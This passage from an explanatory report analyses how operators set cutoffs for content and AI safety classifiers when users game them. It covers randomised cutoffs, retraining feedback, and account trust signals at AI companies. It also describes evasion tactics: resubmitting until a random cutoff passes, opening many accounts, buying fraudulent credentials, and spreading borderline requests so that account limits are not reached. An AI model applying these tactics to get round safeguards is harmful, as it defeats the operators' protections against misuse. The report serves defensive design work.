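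In the two cases the paper plots, a fixed cutoff chosen with the adaptive attacker in mind was hardly better than one chosen without considering that attacker. Randomising the cutoff saved more than 10% in both cases, and the attacker responded with attacks less than half as strong.

The odds in one of these cases would be hard to use in a comment filter. The defender used its most lenient cutoff 54% of the time, but 13.5% of the time it used one that flags nearly 80% of harmless activity. Using that strict cutoff even this often means flagging about 11% of all harmless activity. A security team can quickly check a flagged login and dismiss it, but a website that blocked most of its users' comments about one time in seven would drive many of them away. The savings are also calculated for a perfectly rational attacker, and Lisý and colleagues did not observe how real attackers responded.

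### Attackers whose payoffs differ or are unknown

In the examples so far, an attacker who gets caught loses the reward, but someone who puts a malicious app in an online store can make money before the store removes it. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study an attacker who keeps the reward and pays a penalty if detected. The defender should still randomise, choosing each cutoff with a probability mainly proportional to how fast the attacker's reward rises at that point.

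The penalty matters much more in this version. If the spammer in the first example kept the 7 even when caught, a penalty of 2 would still leave 5, which is more than the 4 from the milder message. Unless the penalty was more than 3, no odds of being caught would change the spammer's choice. For content that does its damage before the filter acts, an operator should therefore raise the penalty before considering randomising.

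The defender also has to know the attacker's payoffs to calculate the odds. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) relaxes this requirement. Its defender knows only which kinds of attacker are possible and how likely each one is, and the best defence still involves a random cutoff. In both papers, however, the cutoff applies to a score based on what attackers stand to gain, whereas a safety classifier's score may be only loosely related to an item's value to the sender.

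### An experiment with spam

People may find a random filter harder to beat than the theory suggests, because they also have to learn how it works. Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, tested this with 265 people recruited online, who completed 482 tasks. In each task, a participant edited a spam or phishing email to get it past a naive Bayes filter while keeping it as close as possible to the original. They had 20 attempts and learned after each one whether it had passed. They earned more the closer their best successful version was to the original.

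In some tasks, chosen at random, the filter reversed 10% of its decisions.

| | Ordinary filter | Filter that reversed 10% of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Average evasion score | 26.9 | 20.3 |
| Submissions that the filter blocked | 77% | 82% |

The second row understates the effect. The filter classified most submissions as spam, so most of the reversals let an email through. If people had submitted the same emails as before, the reversals would have lowered the blocked share from 77% to about 72%. The share was actually 82%, so the filter must have classified about 90% of the submissions as spam before the reversals. The participants were therefore writing much worse disguises.

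The effect carried over to later submissions, with each earlier reversal multiplying the odds of failure by about 1.5. A lucky pass probably misled people, who then built their next version on a draft that the filter would normally have caught. They also made slightly fewer edits per attempt when the filter was random.

This is good evidence that random reversals can confuse people who don't expect them, but weaker evidence of how they affect people who do. Ke and colleagues didn't tell participants beforehand whether the filter made random reversals. Anyone who knew that it did could have sent the original spam 20 times unchanged, with an 88% chance that at least one copy would pass. The participants were also not practised spammers.

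Reversing decisions at random adds many errors because it affects every item, not just those near the cutoff. In the sample of 10,000 comments, a fixed cutoff of 0.70 blocks 190 harmless comments and lets 100 harmful ones through, before any gaming. Reversing 10% of decisions would raise these figures to 1,102 and 130. The weighted error total would rise from 690 to 1,752, even if the reversals stopped all gaming. A recipe that scores 0.02 would have a one in ten chance of being blocked, whereas it would always pass with a random cutoff between 0.60 and 0.80.

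Ke and colleagues found that the more of an email's words the filter took into account, the harder the email was to disguise. This is another obstacle to evasion, and it doesn't depend on chance. Engineers often reduce a classifier to a small set of telling words to keep it simple, but doing so may make it easier to game.

### A chance of passing that falls gradually

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, look for the best random rule when both wrong decisions and honest users' effort count against it. They prove that, for a broad class of manipulation costs, there is a best rule under which nobody gains by changing anything.

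In the running example, passing is worth 10 to the user and lowering the score costs 50 per unit. The operator draws each cutoff uniformly at random between 0.60 and 0.80. An item that scores 0.60 or less always passes, one that scores 0.70 has a 50% chance, and one that scores 0.80 or more never passes. Lowering a score from 0.75 to 0.70 raises the chance of passing by 25 percentage points, which is worth 2.5 but also costs 2.5, so the user gains nothing by doing it. The slope condition for graded consequences applies here too, with the chance of passing in place of the size of the audience.

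Randomising the cutoff causes mistakes on both sides of 0.70. If scores are evenly spread, the operator blocks on average a quarter of the harmless items between 0.60 and 0.70 and passes a quarter of the harmful ones between 0.70 and 0.80. The next table compares random and fixed cutoffs for the sample of 10,000 comments, assuming everyone who would gain by rewording does so. As before, the last column counts every 10 units of harmless authors' effort as 1.

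| Design | Error total | Harmless authors' effort | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff of 0.70 | 2,020 | 850 | 2,105 |
| Fixed cutoff of 0.50 | 690 | 2,850 | 975 |
| Random cutoff from 0.60 to 0.80 | 896 | 0 | 896 |
| Random cutoff from 0.50 to 0.70 | 850 | 0 | 850 |

The random cutoffs have the lowest combined totals, but an operator that cares only about errors would choose the fixed cutoff of 0.50. Braverman and Garg note that their theorem fails if honest users' effort counts for less than wrong decisions.

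A random cutoff between 0.50 and 0.70 gives comments the same total audience, on average, as a slope that reduces each comment's audience over that range. If harm is proportional to audience, showing half of the comments to everyone does as much harm on average as showing all of them to half the audience. For a threat or a home address, the random cutoff is better, because a blocked item reaches nobody. A random cutoff also suits systems that can't reduce an audience, such as an AI model that either answers a request or doesn't.

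Randomising the cutoff is most useful when users can change their scores so easily that no fixed cutoff works. If lowering the score cost only 12.5 per unit, the reach would be 0.80, and even the strictest cutoff couldn't stop people whose comments start just above 0.70. In Braverman and Garg's minimal example, half the population is qualified, and the rest can pass as qualified at a cost of half the value of being accepted. Any fixed rule gets half the decisions wrong, because it accepts or rejects everyone. A rule that always accepts people who look qualified and accepts everyone else half the time gives nobody a reason to pretend, and it gets 75% of decisions right.

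Even the best random rule becomes less accurate when manipulation is easier, because the chance of passing has to fall more gradually from one score to the next.

### The temptation to return to a fixed cutoff

Suppose the random cutoff works and nobody rewords comments to lower their scores. Blocking everything above 0.70 would then produce the fewest errors. An operator that announced a random cutoff between 0.60 and 0.80 but secretly used 0.70 would cut its error total from 896 to 690. No individual user could tell at first, but regular users would eventually notice that comments like theirs at 0.75 never passed and those at 0.65 always did. They would start rewording comments to get under 0.70 again, and the error total would rise towards 2,020.

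Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one, the operator could do even better by abandoning it after users have responded. The rule therefore works only if the operator commits to it and users believe the commitment. An operator could generate its cutoffs with a secret key, keep a record of them, and have an independent auditor check that they match the published odds.

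Dritsoula and colleagues describe their random rule as stable. In their model, the attacker and defender choose at the same time. The attacker keeps mixing attacks of different strengths, so the defender never sees scores free of gaming and has no better rule to switch to. A platform whose abusive users game whatever cutoff it has is closer to this situation than to one in which everyone has stopped gaming the cutoff.

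Braverman and Garg suggest that institutions that can't commit to randomising their decisions could add noise to the information they use instead. A regulator could restrict what kinds of information a decision-maker receives, so that even a fixed cutoff produces somewhat uncertain results for the user. In some of their examples, this makes decisions more accurate and fairer to a minority who find manipulation harder or easier than the majority do. Restricting information is also easier to enforce than randomising decisions, because a decision-maker can't use information it doesn't have.

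They also point out that an applicant may face several decision-makers. If three video sites each independently have a 50% chance of blocking a clip, the uploader has an 87.5% chance of getting it onto at least one of them. Each site then blocks too rarely for the group as a whole, but no single site has much reason to block more often.

### Randomising between different classifiers

An operator can also choose at random between two classifiers that examine different features. Suppose one filter checks an advertisement's wording and another checks its links. Disguising either feature costs the sender $6, disguising both costs $12, and getting through is worth $10. If the operator always uses the wording filter, the sender disguises the wording and comes out $4 ahead. If the operator tosses a coin for each message, disguising one feature costs $6 for a 50% chance of passing, which is worth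 $5. Disguising both costs $12 to gain $10. Both options lose money on average, so the sender is better off giving up.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, give two conditions under which some random mixture does better than any fixed classifier:

- even the best fixed classifier makes mistakes once users have responded to it
- at least two different classifiers share that lowest error rate, and no best response to one is also a best response to the other.

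The first condition nearly always holds. Geary and Gouk consider the second realistic when the data contain redundant information, because two equally good classifiers may then rely on different features. The second condition is less natural for two cutoffs on a single score, because they would rarely have exactly the same error rate, and an item that passes the stricter cutoff also passes the other.

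They also state that the best random classifier can never be worse than the best fixed one. This is true by definition, because they count a fixed classifier as a random one that always makes the same choice. An operator who picks the wrong odds can still easily do worse than with a fixed cutoff.

The proof that a mixture does strictly better assumes that users' best response to a classifier is also the worst response for the designer. That is reasonable for spammers. But randomising could also discourage harmless authors whom the platform was counting on to reword their comments, and the filter would then make more mistakes, as it can with a hidden cutoff. The result is more persuasive for a filter aimed at commercial spam than for one that mostly deals with ordinary people.

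Experiments give some support for randomising. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) randomises both the classifier and the simulated attacks. On tasks including spam and malware detection, this method detected more attacks than other hardened classifiers at the same rate of false alarms. It kept this advantage against kinds of attack it wasn't designed for. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton and Melrod, 2026) studies a designer who learns from one user at a time. It gives the first randomised method to improve on the best known guarantee for fixed methods, but the method does so only when the number of users is below a certain limit.

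### Repeated tries

A random cutoff removes the reason to change an item, but its author can still benefit from resubmitting it. If the cutoff is drawn uniformly between 0.60 and 0.80 for each submission, a comment that scores 0.75 has a 25% chance of passing each time. If resubmitting carries no penalty, the author can submit the same comment until it passes.

| Chance of passing on each try | After 5 tries | After 10 tries | After 100 tries |
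|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76% | 94% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |

Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, observe that even a randomised classifier that is 99% accurate on each item will probably make a mistake within a few hundred attempts. The remedy is to reuse each random draw, so that repeated attempts get the same answer. The operator then has to decide which attempts share a draw.

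The operator can draw a single cutoff at random and use it for everything. Resubmitting then no longer helps, but users can search for the cutoff as they would for any other hidden cutoff.

A classifier can also calculate the cutoff from the item itself. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, that uses hashing to assign each item a cutoff that looks random but never changes. Identical copies always get the same decision, but two almost identical items can get unrelated cutoffs, so a spammer can get a new cutoff by adding a comma.

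Wu and colleagues therefore propose hashing that tends to put similar items in the same group and gives the whole group one cutoff. The spammer then has to change the message substantially to get a new draw, which takes more work. This protection depends on the measure of similarity. If the measure treats "viagra" and "vi@gra" as unrelated, the spammer can get a new draw by changing one character. The operator also has to include a secret key in the calculation, or someone with a copy of the software could work out every cutoff in advance.

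An operator can also give each account a lasting random cutoff. This stops a user from getting a comment through by resubmitting it, but frequent users will learn their own cutoff and can aim just under it. People can also open more accounts. The Twitch audit needed 30, and with 30 random draws there is nearly an 80% chance that at least one account has a cutoff above 0.79.

Grouping similar items seems the best choice for most platforms, because it makes retrying difficult and doesn't let users learn one cutoff that applies to everything they write. The operator should combine it with a limit on how often an account can submit new versions after a block. A platform shouldn't rely on a random cutoff if accounts are free and it can't recognise near-copies.

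### Is it fair to decide by chance?

If the cutoff is random, a filter can block one person's comment and allow an identical comment that someone else posts the same day. Drawing the cutoff once for each distinct comment and reusing it prevents this, but two different comments that are equally harmless and have the same score can still be treated differently.

Fixed cutoffs have a similar problem. If everyone knows the cutoff is 0.70, someone whose comment starts at 0.89 can put 9.5 units of effort into rewording it and get it through, while someone who starts at 0.91 gives up. In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, Zuo and Khalili (2026) prove that, under mild assumptions about the score, a fixed cutoff always creates such a jump in both the outcome and people's effort. A random cutoff can avoid the jump if no narrow range of values is too likely. If the cutoff were drawn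 evenly between 0.60 and 0.80, the two people would have about a 55% and a 45% chance of getting their comments through.

In their model, users find out which cutoff the operator has drawn and then respond to it. Randomising then gives similar people similar chances but doesn't deter gaming, since people will game whichever cutoff applies. Braverman and Garg's version does both because users respond before the draw. Its condition for preventing gaming has the same form as Zuo and Khalili's condition for fairness. Both limit how much the chance of passing can differ between similar items, so an operator doesn't have to choose between fairness and preventing gaming.

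This defence appeals to equal chances, but people also care about outcomes. If a harmless comment scores 0.65 and is blocked, it is little comfort to its author that every other comment with that score had the same 25% chance of a block. The objection is stronger when more is at stake. People may accept chance in deciding whether a joke appears on a forum, but probably not in deciding whether they get a loan.

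Appeals can correct much of the bad luck. In the sample of 10,000 comments, the random cutoff between 0.60 and 0.80 blocks about 71 harmless comments that a fixed cutoff of 0.70 would have passed. If all 71 authors appealed, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each could restore them in less than two and a half hours. The reviewer should judge the comment against the written rule, not against that day's cutoff. An appeal judged against the cutoff would always fail, because the comment did score above it.

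Using chance only to decide which items a person checks is better still. In Lisý and colleagues' password example, crossing the cutoff triggers a manual inspection, which does very little harm to an innocent user. The operator can then make strict cutoffs more likely, because a strict cutoff takes up reviewers' time but doesn't silence anyone. This approach depends on having enough reviewers.

Randomising the cutoff makes restrictions harder to explain. European law requires operators to notify users of a restriction and give the reason, and "your comment might have passed with another draw" would sound like an admission that nothing was wrong with the comment. An operator that randomises should at least disclose this and publish the range of cutoffs. It should also avoid telling people that they broke a rule when it knows only that a classifier gave their comment a doubtful score.

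The law may prohibit randomised decisions in some fields. Braverman and Garg mention legal restrictions under which applicants with identical features must get identical outcomes. Geary and Gouk accept that existing regulations may limit the use of random classifiers and suggest reconsidering those rules. Neither paper names a particular law, so an operator would need legal advice for its own field and country. The rules are probably stricter for lending and hiring than for spam filtering.

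### Evidence from live systems

The support for random cutoffs comes from proofs, simulations and one experiment with paid volunteers. None of these studies reports a deployed safety classifier that draws its cutoff at random. Companies might prefer not to disclose that they use one, so it is unclear whether any do.

A platform could test randomised cutoffs with the kind of forum experiment described earlier. It should count harmful comments and also measure how often people resubmit blocked comments unchanged. Frequent resubmission would be the first sign that users had learned that a blocked comment might get through on another try.

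## Changing the cutoff over time and judging accounts as well as requests

Operators rarely leave a cutoff unchanged, because the classifier needs correcting as spammers find new tricks and harmless users take up new subjects. People can respond to each correction, so operators have to consider where a series of changes will lead. They can also judge a message partly by who sent it and what else that person has sent.

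### The update cycle

A platform that updates its filter every month could go through these steps:

1. Draw a random sample of permitted comments, with extra ones from just below the cutoff, and another of blocked comments.
2. Have people label both samples against the written rule.
3. Move the cutoff or retrain the classifier, depending on where the mistakes are.
4. Test the new version on labelled comments it hasn't learned from, including disguised ones, and release it.
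5. Watch the counts on both sides of the cutoff, and give users time to respond before drawing the next sample.

The two options in the third step, moving the cutoff and retraining the classifier, solve different problems. If the platform moves the cutoff from 0.70 to 0.60, every comment keeps its score, and only comments between those values are treated differently. Retraining changes the scores, which the platform needs for comments far below any practical cutoff, such as the respelled insult that scored 0.20. Anthropic also retrained its classifier when it revised Fable 5's biology safeguards.

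Retraining a classifier changes which comments score above a cutoff of 0.70. If the new version scores most comments slightly lower, the filter becomes more lenient even though nobody chose to make it so. The platform should therefore choose the cutoff again after retraining, and rescore old comments with the new version before comparing counts from different months.

An operator that starts with a strict cutoff can loosen it in small steps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, give a rule for how large each step can be. The operator may move to a new cutoff if

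harm the new cutoff would miss among current items + margin for sampling error + allowance for users' response × size of the move ≤ limit

Suppose the platform will tolerate 200 missed harmful comments in 10,000. At its current cutoff of 0.50, everyone who can get under the cutoff by rewording does so, and the filter misses 100. The sampling margin is 20, and the platform assumes that raising the cutoff by 0.01 lets at most 16 more harmful comments through. It can therefore raise the cutoff by 0.05, because 100 + 20 + 16 × 5 = 200. In the running example, the filter would miss about 175 at the new cutoff of 0.55 once people had responded. With the sampling margin added, that leaves almost no room to raise the cutoff again.

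If the allowance is large enough, every cutoff along the way stays within the limit with high probability. Li and colleagues acknowledge that operators usually don't know the right allowance and must estimate it from their knowledge of the field. If each 0.01 really let 30 more harmful comments through, the cutoff of 0.55 would miss 250. The method also needs each sample to show spammers' full response to the last change. If the platform took a sample before spammers had learned of that change, the next change would look safer than it is.

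### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out the theory of such feedback in their 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*, which the later review of the same name builds on. In their model, each version of a classifier changes the data, and the operator fits the next version to the changed data. A classifier is performatively stable if retraining on the data that result from its use gives the same classifier.

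They prove that retraining settles on a single stable classifier if

ε × β ÷ γ < 1

Here ε is how far the data move when the classifier's parameters change by one unit, β limits how quickly the slope of the operator's loss can change, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable classifier by at most this ratio.

Suppose that whenever the platform lowers its cutoff by 0.10, users lower their scores enough that the best cutoff for the new comments falls by 0.05, a ratio of 0.5. If the stable cutoff is 0.60 and the platform starts at 0.70, the next cutoffs are 0.65, 0.625, 0.613 and 0.606, so four rounds remove more than 90% of the distance to the stable cutoff. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that retraining slows down as the ratio approaches 1. With a ratio of 0.9, removing 90% of the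 distance takes 22 rounds, or almost two years of monthly updates. With a ratio of 1.5, a cutoff that starts at 0.62 moves away from 0.60, to 0.63, 0.645 and 0.668.

Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining with credit records for 18,357 people, who could change three features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when people could change these features only a little, and failed to settle when they could change them a lot. The simulated borrowers wanted the lowest possible predicted risk, though, so a small change in the classifier always produced a small response. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), performative prediction differs from strategic classification mainly in assuming such smooth responses instead of modeling what users want.

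Cutoffs often break the assumption. Suppose a filter estimates what share of messages containing a certain phrase are spam, and blocks all messages containing it if the estimate is at least 0.5. Spammers drop the phrase when the filter blocks it and return to it when the filter stops. If the platform retrains the filter each month on the previous month's messages, the estimates alternate between 1 and 0, and each is wrong by the time it takes effect. This is a version of an example from *Performative Prediction* in which no stable estimate exists.

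*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a random mixture of classifiers can be stable even when no single classifier is. The method picks at random from all the versions so far. It works if the versions together did nearly as well on the data that arrived as the best single classifier would have. Retraining on everything collected so far can meet this condition. In the spam example, the estimates become 1, 0, 0.50, 0.33, 0.50, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.43, so they approach 0.5 although the spammers keep coming and going.

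Keeping old data therefore dampens the swings, but it also makes the filter slower to detect a new trick. The steadier estimates can still be inaccurate. If a phrase is always spam one month and never the next, an estimate near 0.5 has an average squared error of about 0.25. This is better than the error of 1 from using only the latest month's data, but still poor.

Retraining can settle even when feedback is strong if part of what the model predicts doesn't depend on the model. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes a video site that shows a video more prominently when it expects people to watch for longer, which makes them watch for longer. Suppose the video's quality accounts for 10 minutes of watch time and each predicted minute adds 1.2 more. If the first prediction is 20 minutes, retraining raises it to 34, then 50.8, and it keeps rising. Hardt adds a penalty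 for large predictions. If the penalty halves each new prediction, the predictions instead fall to 17, 15.2 and 14.1, and eventually settle at 12.5.

If the feedback is equally strong for every video, the settled predictions still rank the videos by quality, but their values are wrong, so an operator using them as a score would have to set a new cutoff. This result is less helpful against gaming, because each video's quality stays the same in Hardt's model, whereas spammers can make a once-innocent phrase a sign of spam.

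### A settled cutoff that isn't the best one

Retraining can also settle on the wrong cutoff. Suppose the platform in the running example adjusts its cutoff in steps of 0.01. Before each update, everyone within reach of the current cutoff rewords their comments to score just below it. The platform then checks whether also blocking comments that score up to 0.01 below the cutoff would lower its error total. Assume the original scores are spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.70 and from 0.70 to 0.90.

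| Cutoff | Penalty for letting those comments through | Penalty for blocking them | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,513 | 199 | Lower it |
| 0.60 | 888 | 399 | Lower it |
| 0.55 | 575 | 499 | Lower it |
| 0.54 | 513 | 519 | Keep it |

After 16 updates, the cutoff settles at 0.54 with an error total of 956. A cutoff of 0.50 would have a total of 690. The platform doesn't find this better cutoff because it tests a cutoff of 0.53 on comments that people wrote for a cutoff of 0.54. The move appears to block 519 harmless comments, but almost all their authors would reword again and pass. Only people whose comments originally scored between 0.73 and 0.74 would give up, and most of those comments are harmful.

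Perdomo and colleagues call a classifier performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss after people have responded to it. In strategic classification, this is the designer's best move in the Stackelberg game. The paper shows that stable and optimal classifiers are close together when users respond weakly and the loss curves sharply enough, but neither condition holds here. To get from 0.54 to 0.50, the platform needs an estimate of users' reach, or an experiment in a few forums with a cutoff well away from the current one.

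### Learning from items that people have already changed

In online strategic classification, an operator updates its classifier as people arrive one at a time. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) models an operator that publishes a classifier, receives an item that someone may have changed to get past it, and then learns whether the item was harmful. The operator never sees the original item or learns how hard the change was to make, which can differ from person to person.

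In this model, only spammers change their emails. Dong and colleagues made this assumption because a filter designed for everyone to adapt may be accurate only if legitimate senders also disguise their emails. A strict cutoff puts the same burden on harmless users.

They measure success by

Stackelberg regret = operator's total loss − total loss of the best fixed classifier, if people had responded to that classifier instead

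The last condition matters because people would respond to a new cutoff too. With a known cutoff of 0.70, the platform would estimate from its records that a cutoff of 0.69 would have had an error total of about 706. Once people responded to 0.69, the total would have been about 1,954.

Dong and colleagues give a method whose average regret shrinks towards zero. The operator can calculate how a slightly different filter would have treated a legitimate email, because the sender would have written the same thing. For spam, it knows only how the filter it used performed, so it has to learn by trying small variations. The operator therefore learns faster when a smaller share of senders adapt.

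The method requires the cost of manipulation to rise faster than the size of the change, so it doesn't cover the running example, where the cost is a constant 50 per unit. It also assumes that spammers gain from every reduction in their score, even if they have already passed. And the operator needs a correct label for every item, which few platforms could afford.

People who can't see the current classifier may also respond to old ones. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies users who respond to a weighted average of past classifiers, as college applicants might rely on earlier years' admission scores. The longer the users' memory, the more mistakes the operator can make. If each older classifier counts 90% as much as the one after it, the operator can make about ten times as many mistakes as with a published classifier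 in some worst cases.

These are worst-case results for operators that don't randomise, so a typical platform would lose less. But they are another reason for a platform to announce changes to its cutoff if it relies on harmless users to adapt. This is because people who remember an older, looser cutoff will stop at a score that is still too high, as they did with the hidden cutoff of 0.50.

### How adaptation goes wrong

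Slow labels can leave the operator permanently behind. If reviewers take two months and spammers change their wording every month, each new version of the filter will recognise a trick that spammers have already dropped. Wrong labels do lasting damage too. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) considers several models that affect each other's data, and shows that if retraining misses its target by at most η each round, the system ends up within

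η ÷ (1 − ratio)

of the stable point, where the ratio is again the factor by which each round shrinks the distance. With errors of 0.02 and a ratio of 0.5, the cutoff could stay 0.04 away. With a ratio of 0.9, it could stay 0.20 away. Accurate labels therefore matter most where users respond strongly. An operator with too few reviewers could have them label a small recent sample quickly before they return to the backlog.

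A cutoff can also become steadily stricter because of how the operator samples comments. If reviewers read only permitted comments, they'll find missed harm every month but never a false positive, so every review will give them a reason to tighten the filter. In the earlier example, as the cutoff falls from 0.70 to 0.54, the number of harmless authors who have to reword their comments rises from 170 to 490, and their total effort rises from 850 to about 2,130. Labelling a sample of blocked comments would reveal part of this burden, and a ceiling on the false positive rate would limit it. Appeals also help, but many people whose comments are wrongly blocked won't bother to appeal.

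Finally, users can feed the system misleading data, as in the causative attacks on spam filters described earlier. A group can also mass-report an opponent's harmless posts so that a classifier that learns from reports starts to treat the opponent's views as abuse. Frequent updates increase this risk because bad data take effect sooner. Operators can limit how much any one account contributes to the training data and have their own reviewers check a sample of the reports. They should also test every new version on a fixed set of trusted examples that users can't influence.

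### Cutoffs that depend on the account

Two people who send the same request can differ greatly in how likely they are to intend harm. Suppose people who want to cause harm are 50 times as likely as everyone else to ask a certain question about growing a virus. If one in 1,000 unknown users wants to cause harm, the chance that an unknown user who asks this question does is about 5%. Among staff at laboratories that the operator has checked, the share who want to cause harm might be one in 100,000, which makes the chance about 0.05%. An operator that blocks anything above 1% would block the unknown user's question and allow the staff member's.

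AI companies have begun to use this kind of information. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5* says that the company is reducing false positives partly by considering "a range of account trust signals", but doesn't specify them. OpenAI also uses account information to tighten restrictions. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of computer security requests from accounts the company considers higher risk, and that monitoring of high-risk users takes in more context. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company trained the model itself to be stricter in its refusals for these users.

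Both companies also let some users apply for wider access.

| Scheme | Who it is for | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Organisations that do legitimate life sciences research | Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology, for internal research and development |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security teams with a legitimate defensive purpose | Advanced security capabilities on Claude Mythos 5.2 and 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and on future models |
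| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | People doing defensive security work | Astra's advanced security capabilities, after a first stage limited to a small group of testers |

These terms change quickly. Anthropic's support page said Opus 5.5 wasn't available through the Cyber Verification Program, but Anthropic has since added it. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop its biology access program for Mythos 5.1.

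Verified access lets an operator keep a strict cutoff for the public without imposing it on every professional. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would also stop some legitimate defensive work. Verified access is meant to reduce this problem, but it helps people without a suitable employer less. A student or independent researcher may ask the same harmless questions as a company scientist but have no organisation to apply through.

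Attackers then have a reason to game the credential, whether by setting up a front company, bribing an employee or stealing a verified account. In the running example, lowering a score takes effort every time, whereas a fraudulent credential may cost 1,000 but works for every request. If each request is worth 10, the attacker recovers that cost after 100 requests. Anthropic points to a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programs. Such a state could apply through a real laboratory with real scientists, so checking who applicants are reveals only part of what they intend.

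An operator can make a false credential less useful by limiting it to the work the applicant described, setting it to expire, and refusing some requests from everyone. It should also keep monitoring verified accounts, because someone with a good record may have been waiting to misuse theirs.

Penalties for distrusted accounts have a related weakness. If a flagged account faces a cutoff of 0.50 and a new one faces 0.70, a flagged user will open a new account. The operator has to make new accounts difficult to open or treat them almost as strictly as flagged ones, which is hard on genuine newcomers.

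### Harm spread over many requests

A classifier that judges requests one at a time can miss harm that depends on the combination. Each of 20 questions may have an innocent explanation even if together they describe a plan. A single comment that scores 0.69 is weak evidence about its author, but if an account's comments keep scoring between 0.65 and 0.70, its owner is probably tuning them. OpenAI says that, for similar reasons, it has improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations.

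A simple test is to count how many of an account's last 20 requests scored just below the cutoff. Suppose that 2% of ordinary requests do. If requests are independent,

chance of exactly k in 20 = (number of ways to choose k requests from 20) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁰⁻ᵏ

The results from k = 6 to k = 20 add up to about 2 in a million, so an operator that flags every account with 6 or more will flag about 20 innocent accounts in 10 million.

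That figure doesn't work for people whose jobs involve topics close to what the rule covers. Perhaps 20% of a biologist's requests fall just below the cutoff of a biology classifier, and security staff would have the same problem with a computer security classifier.

| User | Share of requests just below the cutoff | Chance of 6 or more in 20 | Chance of 14 or more in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 2% | 2 in a million | Practically zero |
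| Biologist | 20% | 20% | 2 in a million |
| Someone tuning requests | 50% | 98% | 6% |

If 10,000 of the 10 million users are biologists, the test will flag about 2,000 of them. The operator could raise the limit for biologists to 14, which would bring the false alarm rate back to 2 in a million. But the test would then catch only 6% of people who tune half their requests, and anyone who could pass as a biologist would benefit from the higher limit. Someone who understands the work should therefore review flagged accounts from sensitive fields.

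Ordinary users' requests aren't independent either. A novelist working on a poisoning scene might send 20 related questions in one evening, and an AI agent can generate hundreds of requests for a single task. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate long-running agent tasks. Counting separate conversations or days instead of requests would reduce such false alarms.

More tests also produce more false flags. Someone who sends 1,000 requests is tested 50 times, once for each set of 20. If all 10 million users sent that many, the operator would wrongly flag nearly 1,000 ordinary accounts instead of 20.

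### Privacy and shared accounts

To judge an account's history, the operator has to retain that history. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention by default for its Mythos models. It is developing a system that runs automated safety checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, so that Anthropic doesn't need to retain it. Until that system is ready, eligible Cyber Verification Program customers who already have a zero-retention agreement can keep zero retention for Mythos 5.2.

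A shorter record protects privacy but hides slow patterns. Someone who sends one borderline request a week will have only four or five in any 30 days and won't reach a limit of 6. Keeping records for a year would reveal the pattern, but the operator would also be storing a year of everyone else's questions about their health, work and relationships. If the operator kept only the scores and deleted the text, reviewers couldn't check whether the flagged requests were harmful, and even a list of scores for biology or violence can reveal something about a person.

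An account isn't always one person. If 50 employees share an account, the company's few security specialists can get everyone flagged, while one abusive employee may go unnoticed among the others' requests. Conversely, one person with four accounts can send five borderline requests from each without reaching the limit on any. The operator can link accounts that use the same device or payment card, but this requires more personal data and may treat members of a household as one person.

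### The account limit is another cutoff

Someone who learns that 6 requests in 20 just below the cutoff will get an account flagged can stop at 5. That is still a quarter of their requests, more than 12 times the ordinary rate. The operator has the same options as with a cutoff for single requests, such as adding a safety margin, keeping the limit secret or randomizing it.

Graded consequences work particularly well for account limits because the operator can match each consequence to the number of false alarms. About 6,000 innocent accounts in 10 million would reach a count of 4, which is too many for suspensions but acceptable for an extra automated check that users don't notice. At a count of 6, a person could review the account. Suspension should depend on what that person finds, because losing an account hurts a harmless user far more than having one comment blocked.
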